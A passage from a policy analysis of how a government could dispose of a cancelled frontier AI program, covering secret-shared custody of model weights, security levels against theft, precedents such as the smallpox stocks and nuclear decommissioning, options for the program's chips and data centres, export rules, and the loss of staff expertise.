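Requiring four of five key shares to open the archive seems sensible for a dangerous model, because losing the key would only delete a model that the government might have deleted anyway. Any two holders can also make the archive permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, as long as nobody has copied them. The holders need to be independent of each other in practice, because if all five answer to the same president, one order could open the archive.

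#### Access and review

Each request to open the archive should state who wants to use the model, for what purpose and for how long. Every holder should keep its own copy of the access log, so that no single body can rewrite it. The rules should also set a review date, perhaps three years away, on which the holders destroy their shares unless enough of them vote for an extension. If deletion required a vote instead, the model would be kept whenever the committee could not agree.

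#### What the scheme can't protect

Secret sharing protects only the encrypted copies, so an engineer who took the weights home before officials encrypted them doesn't need the key. In *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Whoever generates the key also sees all of it, so representatives of several holders should watch it being generated and then destroy the machine used.

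A single authorised use also recreates a usable copy. The holders combine their shares, a computer decrypts the weights, and anyone who controls that computer can copy them. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the room would help. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take 93 days to leave, and a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take 23. A two-week study could therefore finish before a whole copy could leak through the connection. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out, and the holders should destroy the computer afterwards.

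Stolen tapes are a risk even if the thief lacks the key, because somebody may break the encryption decades later. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for that purpose. Changing the encryption on tapes still in custody does not protect the stolen ones.

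A vault can't hold everything the program learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of them in a short conversation.

### How well anyone can guard weights

RAND's 2024 study is the usual starting point for judging the security of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 security and AI experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professionals who make only a moderate effort. A dangerous model needs one of the higher levels.

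| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dedicated storage devices, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

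RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts disagreed about what it would take, including whether the number of people with access had to be cut to the low tens, and some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. At every level, good security around one copy is useless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

A retired model should be easier to protect than a working one. RAND's researchers assumed that a commercial model has to be online for its users, and they were pessimistic mainly about defending systems connected to the internet. The custodian of a retired model can leave it unplugged for years. The main risks are then physical theft, dishonest staff and the occasional authorised session. Governments have long experience of guarding secrets against theft and dishonest staff.

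Companies are still far from level 5 with their working models. Faisal relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. Anthropic disputes the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Its own latest assessment, summarised in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. But Anthropic says that these protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no frontier developer can stop them yet.

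A task force that includes security staff from AI companies is trying to work out what level 5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its draft, is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Weights would be kept in enclaves with no outside network connection, inside buildings built like those used for top-secret intelligence. Large transfers would have to go on encrypted drives, and staff in the secure areas would work in pairs.

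The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It published the requirements with long lead times first, because nobody can construct such a building or develop secure chips quickly. A government that cancelled a program tomorrow would have to use an existing vault for classified material, and it shouldn't assume that its ordinary networks are safe enough. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese attacks on several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

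### The smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus is a useful test of whether a temporary hold stays temporary. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, two years after a laboratory outbreak in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. Countries destroyed their samples or sent them away, and by the mid-1980s only two laboratories officially held the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

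WHO advisers recommended destroying the last stocks by the end of 1993. The deadline moved to June 1995 and then June 1999. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it let them keep it without a fixed date for destruction, so that scientists could finish work on vaccines, drugs and tests. The assembly has discussed the question again several times since, and both laboratories still have the virus.

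The delays were partly justified. Scientists used live virus to test new treatments, and US regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. But there was always another useful experiment to do, and the two governments responsible for destroying the virus were the ones that most wanted to keep it. The Soviet Union also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two official custodians, so international approval did not guarantee that a custodian had good intentions.

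Even the inventory of smallpox stocks proved wrong in 2014, when workers clearing a cold-storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Destroying the official stocks would therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Similarly, deleting a model offers less protection once others can train an equivalent.

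The stored US plutonium followed a similar course, but some custodians eventually destroy their stocks. After vets eradicated rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, the Pirbright Institute in England destroyed more than 3,000 stored samples in 2019. It had sequenced their genomes first, so researchers kept much of the information they wanted. That wouldn't work for a model, because a complete record of the weights would be a copy of the model. A government could instead keep the test results and a sample of harmless outputs, then delete the weights.

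These cases suggest that a review date is a weak safeguard if the custodian benefits from an extension, though there are too few of them to support a general rule. Deletion by default would help, as would recording at the start which experiments justify keeping the model, so that the case for storage ends when they are finished.

### Giving the weights to somebody else

Transferring the weights saves the government the work of custody, but the government can't reliably reverse a transfer. A recipient that returns the weights may still have a copy, and will have learned from using the model.

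| Recipient | Main attraction | What the government can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency | The public keeps the benefit of its spending | Uses and altered copies that the agency has already made |
| The original company | It knows how to run and protect the model | Knowledge and training data it passes to later models |
| An ally or international body | Other states can share control | The recipient's possession of a working copy |
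| The public | Anyone can study or use the model | The release itself |

#### Another agency and Total Information Awareness

Another agency is often the easiest recipient, because the government keeps ownership and needs no sale or treaty. Such a transfer also makes it easy for a cancelled program to continue under another name. Total Information Awareness is the best-known example. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set it up in 2002 to develop software that would search travel, financial, medical and other records for signs of terrorist planning. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran the program. Critics from both parties saw it as mass surveillance of Americans, and renaming it Terrorism Information Awareness did not end their objections.

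In September 2003 Congress cut off the program's funding and closed the office that ran it. But the same law let work continue on certain counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted overseas or against people who weren't US citizens.

Shane Harris reported in National Journal in 2006 that two of the program's main parts had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency. One was the prototype system meant to tie the tools together, renamed Basketball. The other was Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, renamed Topsail. Some of the same contractors kept working on them. When a senator asked about the move at a public hearing that February, General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, would answer only in closed session.

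The law itself proves that Congress let some of the work continue. Harris's account of where it went is credible and relies on documents and people involved, but it doesn't show that the NSA ever ran the complete system Congress had rejected. The transfers may well have been legal, but the public thought a program had ended when only its office and name had gone. To avoid this with an AI program, a cancellation law should list the weights, code and contracts it covers and require any new owner to report publicly that it has them. It should also cover models trained from the original weights, or an agency could alter those weights slightly and call the result a new project.

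#### The original company

Returning a model to the company that built it makes sense if the company already has the original weights. If an agency trained the model further on secret data, it should return only the original version, because the altered weights might reveal the data. The government should expect the company to train its next model on the returned model's answers. Deleting the old weights afterwards wouldn't remove what the new model had learned.

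Companies can also fail or change owners. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for somebody else to take over the weights until they are safe to release. A government should put a similar arrangement in the transfer contract. Otherwise a bankruptcy court might sell a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

#### An ally or an international body

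An ally may be able to store the weights more securely, and transferring them would make a secret restart harder. But unlike Ukraine's warheads, the weights can be copied, so the country could transfer them and still keep a copy. The ally's next government may also be less friendly, and the country could then put little trust in a promise to return the weights.

No international body is known to hold a frontier model in custody. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to member states whose supply fails, so states can agree to let an international body control sensitive material. However, the agency can check that no uranium is missing by weighing it, while a custodian of a model has no equivalent check because copying the model leaves the original intact.

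Sharing control of the key would usually be safer than sharing the weights. A government could encrypt the archive twice and give an ally the entire second key. The ally could then block any use of the archive, but couldn't run the model on its own. This arrangement wouldn't protect against a copy that the first government had hidden.

#### The public

Public release may be the best option for a harmless model. Universities could study it, small firms could build on it, and nobody would have to pay for guards. Some users asked Anthropic to publish its old models. Mowshowitz objects that this would expose trade secrets and might not be good for the models, since anyone could do as they liked with them.

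RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model is pointless once the model is public. A government can take down the download page, but it can't recall the files people have already saved. Users can also train the model further to remove its safety limits, so before the release, testers need to check what it could do without those limits.

Model weights shared with a limited group can leak to the public. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A government that wants outside research without this risk can keep the model on its own machines, let researchers send it questions, and decide later whether to publish the weights.

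## What to do with the data centres and chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips fills large buildings and uses as much electricity as a small city, so a government can control it far more easily than a file of model weights. Owners of closed nuclear plants face a similar task when they decommission an expensive site with dangerous contents and neighbours who want proof that the job is finished. Regulators have spent decades writing rules for this work.

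### Closing a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets owners of nuclear plants choose between two decommissioning strategies, described in its *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*. In immediate dismantling, workers remove or clean the contaminated parts soon after the plant closes. In deferred dismantling, the owner guards and maintains the plant while its radioactivity decays, then takes it apart. An owner can also dismantle some parts early and defer the rest. The work must normally finish within 60 years of closure.

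Entombment means encasing the contaminated parts in concrete or another durable material and leaving them there until they are safe. NRC (2014) notes that no plant it licensed had ever used this method. IAEA's *Decommissioning of Facilities*, an international safety standard, rules it out for planned shutdowns, which leaves it for emergencies such as a severe accident.

Waiting to dismantle a nuclear reactor lets its radioactivity fall, so workers can do more by hand and the waste costs less to dispose of. But the owner has to pay for maintenance and surveys during the wait, and according to World Nuclear News' *Planning ahead for decommissioning*, immediate dismantling is expected to cost less overall. Of the 123 power reactors that had shut down by the end of 2009, the IAEA counted 15 fully dismantled, 51 being dismantled, 48 waiting in safe enclosure, 3 entombed and 6 with no strategy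 yet.

The owner of an American nuclear plant has to arrange the money for decommissioning before the plant opens, for example through a trust fund or a guarantee from a parent company. Decommissioning a reactor generally costs $300 million to $400 million. About 70% of owners are allowed to build up the fund while the plant operates, and all owners report on their funding to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every two years.

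When a nuclear plant closes for good, the owner has 30 days to notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After removing the fuel, the owner gives up the right to run the reactor. Within two years of the closure notice, it must submit a report on the planned work, the schedule and the expected cost. The NRC publishes the report and discusses it at a public meeting near the plant. Major work can start 90 days after the NRC receives the report. Until then, the owner can spend up to 3% of the decommissioning fund, and only on planning.

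The NRC releases a site for any use if the remaining radiation would expose a person to less than 25 millirem a year, about 4% of what an average American receives from all sources. The owner must pass a final radiation survey before the NRC ends the licence. Spent fuel is an exception because the United States never built its planned underground repository. Owners can sell most of the land and keep a small licensed parcel where they guard the fuel.

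### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits for US nuclear weapons for about 40 years. Federal agents raided it in 1989 over suspected environmental crimes. According to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rocky Flats, Colorado*, all nuclear production there ended in 1992, when the government cancelled the W-88 warhead program. Officials estimated in 1995 that the cleanup would take 70 years and cost $35 billion, as Government Executive's *Rocky Flats cleanup contract called model for future federal efforts* (2005) reports.

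The cleanup took ten years. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) puts the total cost at about $10 billion in 2005 prices, including roughly $1 billion for pensions and benefits over 60 years and $303 million to look after the site until 2080. The contractor, Kaiser-Hill, demolished hundreds of buildings and dealt with 360 areas of known or suspected contamination. The waste would have filled a 65-storey building with the floor area of a football field.

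The contractor could earn up to $560 million in incentive fees by finishing sooner and spending less. It shared this incentive with its workers, who looked for faster methods. For instance, they cleaned contaminated gloveboxes with a chemical so they could ship them whole instead of cutting them up. They were also lucky that the dry climate and thick shale had stopped the contamination from spreading far.

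GAO was less satisfied with the Department of Energy's checks. The department never independently assessed the quality of the contractor's data, and it dropped part of a planned review of the contractor's radiation scans without documenting why. GAO found the contractor's own controls sound, but a contractor that earns more by finishing early has a reason to search less thoroughly for remaining contamination. A government that offers a company a bonus for emptying data halls quickly should withhold the bonus until someone else has counted the drives and chips.

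Officials planned to turn most of the site into a wildlife refuge, while the department kept the old industrial area closed to the public because of its groundwater treatment systems. Shutting the factory also proved hard to reverse. The United States has had no large pit factory since, and its current plan would restore large-scale production only around 2030, almost four decades after it stopped.

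### What carries over to a data centre

In the IAEA's usage, decommissioning need not involve dismantling. *Independent Oversight of Activities related to Decommissioning* (2024), from the nuclear operators' association WANO, explains that an owner can clean a facility and put its structures to another use, provided nobody expects to use the facility for its old purpose again. This is the natural model for a data centre, because its building, cooling and power supply can serve a hospital network as well as they served the AI program.

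The rule on setting aside money is worth copying, though for a different reason. Unlike a closed reactor, which only costs money, a recently closed cluster may contain chips worth billions of dollars. A ministry that can't pay its guards will be tempted to sell the chips to whoever pays fastest, and an existing fund would give it time to decide what to do with them.

No computing site has a release test like the 25-millirem limit for decommissioned nuclear sites. A sensible test would require the operator to account for every chip and drive in the purchase records, and to destroy the storage or pass an erasure test, with an independent party confirming the result. The test could allow for a few missing chips, since they would add little to anyone's computing power, but it would have to be stricter about missing drives because a single drive could hold the whole model.

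After a nuclear plant closes, its operator can keep the spent fuel on a small guarded parcel and release the rest of the land. Similarly, a government that wants to preserve the weights can move the few tapes that hold them to a vault and release the rest of the data centre, instead of guarding the entire site.

Deferred dismantling suits radioactive material, which becomes less dangerous on its own, but it is a poor fit for chips. As training methods improve, the same stored chip can help produce a more capable model each year. Entombment makes even less sense, since crushing the chips would cost less than filling a valuable building with concrete.

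The comparison also fails because the hazards differ. Ordinary contractors can handle a data centre's batteries, generator fuel, coolant and electronic waste, and the site will not need decades of groundwater monitoring. However, the chips are much easier to move than contaminated concrete. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes. A lorry with a 20-tonne load could take away about 1,000 GPUs, so guards at a closed data centre need to watch the loading dock.

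### What happened to old government supercomputers

Governments have often retired large computers, though usually to make room for better ones. HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shut down Sequoia, once the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, after eight years and planned to dismantle its 96 racks within a few months. When another US centre retired its Hopper machine in 2015, Route Fifty's *Hopper supercomputer, named after trailblazer, reaches end of the road* (2015) predicted that nobody would take it and that it would end up in a shredder like most others.

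#### The auction of Cheyenne

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) used the Cheyenne supercomputer in Wyoming for climate and weather research. NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA* records that Cheyenne ran from January 2017 to the end of 2023, could do 5.34 quadrillion calculations a second and was the world's 20th fastest computer at launch. Pandemic shortages kept it in service two years longer than planned, according to Popular Science's *For sale*.

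The government auctioned the Cheyenne supercomputer for $480,085 in May 2024. Maruccia's *Cheyenne supercomputer sold to the highest bidder for $480,000* puts the machine's development cost at $25 million to $35 million, so it sold for less than 2% of that. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* counts 27 bidders and notes that the 8,064 processors were selling second-hand for around $50 each. At that price, the processors would fetch about $403,000, most of what the buyer paid for the whole machine.

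The cost of electricity explains much of the low price. Cheyenne used 1.7 megawatts, which at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $890,000 a year, nearly twice the winning bid. About 80 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which went on sale in 2022, match Cheyenne's peak speed in the high-precision arithmetic that climate models use, using less than a tenth of the power. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* says that Cheyenne will probably never run again and that owners usually sell such machines in pieces.

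#### Shredding Alpine's disks

Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes in unusual detail how staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee dismantled Alpine, the storage system of the Summit supercomputer, in the summer of 2024. Alpine's 32,494 hard drives could hold 250 petabytes, enough for 250,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. The laboratory first moved the users' data to other systems. Workers then pulled out each drive by hand and put it in a locked bin. A contractor's mobile shredder tore up one drive every ten seconds, and the laboratory recycled the metal.

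The job, which included about 10,000 drives from other systems, took less than two months. In 2019 the laboratory's own staff had taken nine months to dispose of about 20,000 drives, at a higher cost. The shredder could in theory process 3,500 drives a day, so the shredding would have taken about 12 days. Most of the time probably went on removing and moving the drives.

Oak Ridge's shredding of its disks is good evidence that a government can destroy a frontier program's disks within a few months. The shredder left strips a few inches long, which a laboratory might still be able to read. Oak Ridge accepted this because none of the data was classified, but secret model weights would need a stricter method.

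Tracing the drives that had already failed and left the building would also be a large job. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Collection of Disk Failure Events from Alpine* records 3,766 disk failures in almost five years, or about 2.3% of the drives each year.

### How chips age

Most large computers become uneconomic before they stop working. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs and was still the world's ninth most powerful supercomputer when Oak Ridge announced its retirement after almost six years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. About 1% of Cheyenne's nodes failed in its last six months, according to the government's description of the auction lot.

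Chips fail more often in AI training clusters, partly because they run hot and at full load. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions, or about 246, which is equivalent to 1.5% of the chips. At that rate, about 10% would have a problem each year, though engineers can fix some of these without replacing the chip. Even if 10% of the working chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed permanently each year and nobody replaced them, about 59,000 would still work after five years. Chips that are switched off should last longer.

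Companies' accounting estimates of how long the hardware stays useful differ. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. No H100 is seven years old yet, so Cheyenne's sale is only a rough guide to what today's AI chips will fetch at that age.

An H100 chip cost around $8 an hour to rent at the height of the 2023 shortage and less than $3 by late 2025. Prices can rise again when chips are scarce, but over time newer chips do the same work for less money. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the performance of a $30,000 chip would cost about $8,000 five years later.

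#### A stored cluster after five years

A stored cluster also shrinks in comparison with what other developers have. If its share of a leading developer's computing power is s at the start, and that developer's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, its share after t years is:

share = s / g^t

If a government stores 100,000 GPUs while the private developer SpaceXAI has 1.44 million equally good ones, the stored cluster starts at 6.9% of SpaceXAI's total. Epoch researchers estimated in 2025 that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The table compares that rate with slower growth and with a freeze, assuming that every stored chip keeps working.

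| Years in storage | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 1.5 times a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.44% | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.18% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At the fast rate, the stored cluster would be almost irrelevant to the frontier after five years. But if an international agreement stopped everyone from adding chips, the cluster's position relative to the frontier would not decline, so negotiators couldn't assume that old chips would become irrelevant on their own.

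Stored chips can still be dangerous even if they make up only a small share of the computing power at the frontier. If training methods improved by a factor of three each year, the slow end of Barnett's range, then after five years a developer would need only 1/243 of the computing to reach today's capability. The stored chips would be far behind those of the leaders, but they could produce today's most capable models much more easily than when they went into storage.

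### Options for a cluster

A government can combine these options, for example by lending half the chips to universities and storing the rest.

| Option | Who gains capability | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | Universities and public laboratories | Easily, if the government keeps ownership |
| Sale | The buyer | Hardly at all |
| Lease | The tenant, for the length of the lease | When the lease ends |
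| Dispersal | Many small users | Almost impossible |
| Powered-down storage | Nobody, until somebody switches the chips on | Very easily, including by a later government |
| Monitored use | The operator, within agreed limits | Easily, if the host expels the monitors |
| Destruction | Nobody directly | Only by buying new chips |

#### Civilian research

Ageing supercomputers can still be useful to scientists. Oak Ridge had planned to close its Summit supercomputer at the start of 2024 but kept it running for most of another year because researchers still had good uses for it. A cancelled program's AI cluster may suit them less well, because many physics simulations need high-precision arithmetic, and some of the newest AI chips are far slower at this than earlier ones because they were designed to train models faster.

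Most universities might also be unable to afford the running costs. If each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 uses 150 megawatts, and at $60 per megawatt-hour its electricity costs about $79 million a year. The government would have to keep paying these costs, or give each recipient only as many chips as it can afford to run. The government should also review the largest computing jobs, since a university could use the chips to train a frontier model.

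#### Sale or lease

Selling the chips soon after closure brings in the most money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 100,000 new ones would cost $3.1 billion. Used ones would sell for less, and every year of delay would lower the price further.

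The buyers able to pay for a whole cluster are mostly cloud companies and leading AI developers, so a sale could transfer the program's computing power to a private company without slowing the AI race. Another 100,000 chips would increase SpaceXAI's total by about 7%, but would give a smaller developer with 200,000 chips 50% more. During a chip shortage, the sale would give developers computing power that they couldn't have bought new. When chips are plentiful, the buyer would plausibly have bought new ones anyway, but the sale leaves those chips available to its competitors.

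A government that cancelled its program only to save money may not mind selling the chips to a frontier developer. If it cancelled because it feared the technology, such a sale would defeat the purpose. A lease gives the government more control. The contract can ban large training runs and subletting, give inspectors access to the job records, and require the chips to be returned after two years. The hardware would be older by then, but the government could still decide what finally happens to it.

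#### Dispersal

Splitting up a cluster makes it harder to train one large model on its chips, because chips in different cities can't easily exchange data fast enough. It would also benefit hundreds of universities and small firms. But dividing 100,000 chips into groups of 16, each with a different owner, would create 6,250 owners, some of whom would resell their chips without keeping records.

Barnett thinks widespread dispersal of AI hardware might be practically irreversible. He thinks moving many chips into hidden facilities would be easier to reverse, though reversing that would take strong political support. Dispersal also becomes less effective as engineers get better at training models across distant sites. Dispersal seems a bad choice for any government that might later want to limit AI, unless the chips are so old that nobody would want to collect them.

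#### Powered-down storage

Storage lets the owner decide later what to do with the hardware, which is its main attraction and the reason other states will distrust it. A foreign inspector can confirm that the power is off, but the owner could switch it back on the next day. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban may stockpile chips in advance. From outside, a "cancelled" cluster in a military warehouse would look much the same as a stockpile.

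A government can make storage more convincing by separating the parts. It could give another body control of the network switches, which are needed to train a large model across the whole cluster. Somebody could still run an existing model on a single server unless the government locked away the servers' power supplies or the GPUs themselves.

#### Monitored use

Under monitored use, the chips keep running approved work while another party checks what they do. This preserves most of their economic value, but the checks must be able to distinguish approved work from a prohibited training run. Barnett notes that states might find a way to subvert the monitoring, and that suspicion alone could destroy trust in it.

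#### Destruction

Workers can crush a cluster's chips within months. To rebuild the cluster, the owner would then have to buy new chips from a few factories. Inspectors can watch the crushing and check the chips' serial numbers against the manufacturer's records.

If only one government destroyed its chips, this would barely affect frontier AI development. If the world's largest developers had several million chips between them, destroying 100,000 would remove only a few percent of the total, at a cost of up to $3 billion. Destruction makes more sense when rivals agree to destroy chips together, or when a government expects its successor to restart a dangerous program. Otherwise, lending the chips for research or leasing them with strict conditions seems better, because the government can still destroy them later.

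### US export rules on resale

A seller also has to follow export controls, which apply to used chips as well as new ones. The US rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The bureau already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. It now also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers in those countries are more likely to pass chips on.

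The requirement covers transfers inside these five countries. If Malaysia cancelled a national program and wanted to sell its Nvidia chips to a Malaysian company, it would need an American licence. It wouldn't need one if the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States and the seller reported the sale. This exception could push foreign governments to sell to the large American companies that already lead in AI.

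*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under an official opinion from 2009, US export controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting Chinese customers remote access to chips they couldn't import. The new rule requires a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

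Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Operators must count linked data centres together.

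The control also applies to later changes of use. Suppose Norway sold 5,000 H100s to a local cloud company, which rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer a year later. The cloud company would need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export from the United States. A government selling its cluster should therefore make the buyer responsible for licence checks in the contract, and keep records of who received each chip.

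These rules restrict who can use American chips, but not how powerful a model those users can train. A US agency could sell its whole cluster to an American AI company in the United States without an export licence. The new rule also removed an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The details could still change, since the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

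### Gathering chips in monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter control under an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would aim to stop anyone from developing AI far smarter than humans until developers know how to make it safe. States would find their existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside these sites.

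The chip limit supports a limit on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 working at half its peak speed on low-precision numbers does about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the banned level, while a cluster of 100,000 could reach it in less than three hours. But the 16 chips could pass the lower limit in about a week, so inspectors might miss a small run that should have had approval.

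To find the chips, states would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity-use data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later distinguish training a model from running an existing one, which would allow more kinds of safe work with fewer inspections.

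For a cancelled program, this would be a form of monitored use. If its data centre qualified as a monitored site, the government could leave the chips where they are. A military site would be harder to monitor, because the army might refuse to let foreign inspectors in, and a rival would then have to take the government's word for what was inside.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would give up some useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that governments lack the political will for it today. The agreement they propose is untested, and improvements in training could make its limit of 16 chips too high.

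That limit is too high if the program trained a dangerous model before it was cancelled. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so somebody with an undeclared copy of the weights could run it on a legal cluster. Barnett thinks states would then have to monitor even small clusters. They would have to track many more owners, and the more chips an earlier government had sold in small lots, the harder the search would be.

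## What happens to the expert staff

A government can lock up a cancelled program's chips, but the staff will find other jobs and take much of the program's knowledge with them. Some of that knowledge is remembered results. An engineer may recall that one mix of training data worked better than another, or that a promising method stopped working once the model grew beyond a certain size. If the program spent $40 million learning that a method fails, a competitor who hears about it in casual conversation can avoid spending the same amount.

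Judgement takes longer to pass on than written instructions. When a model's errors suddenly increase in the sixth week of training, an experienced engineer can often guess whether the cause is a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a poorly chosen setting. A newcomer with the same manuals may have to test each possibility in turn while 100,000 chips sit idle.

The staff also know how to work as a team, and keep this ability if they leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board agreed to reinstate him within days. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. A company could probably hire the core staff of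 a cancelled national program just as quickly.

### Tacit knowledge and uninventing the bomb

Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that, contrary to common belief, nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They accept that the physics in textbooks will survive, but designing and building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which they compare to knowing how to ride a bicycle. If the last designers died without training successors, a later government would have to repeat something like the original invention.

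Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long it took to copy the first bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the US plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. US designers told Mackenzie and Spinardi that even their best computer programs could not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience.

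The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Dennis describes a cleaner test in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down, yet their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock over the tower that held the device. Livermore also wanted to try new designs and materials, however, which was part of the trouble.

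In the 1960s, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information. They produced a workable design in about three years, but they never had to build it, and weapons experts at the laboratory calculated the results of the tests they proposed. The experiment suggests that competent physicists can reinvent a design. It is little evidence of whether they could cast plutonium or shape explosives.

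Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that a group willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably doesn't stop it. He also points out that equipment can replace skill. Copying DNA in a laboratory now takes a machine and some training, where it once took a technician with exceptional manual skill.

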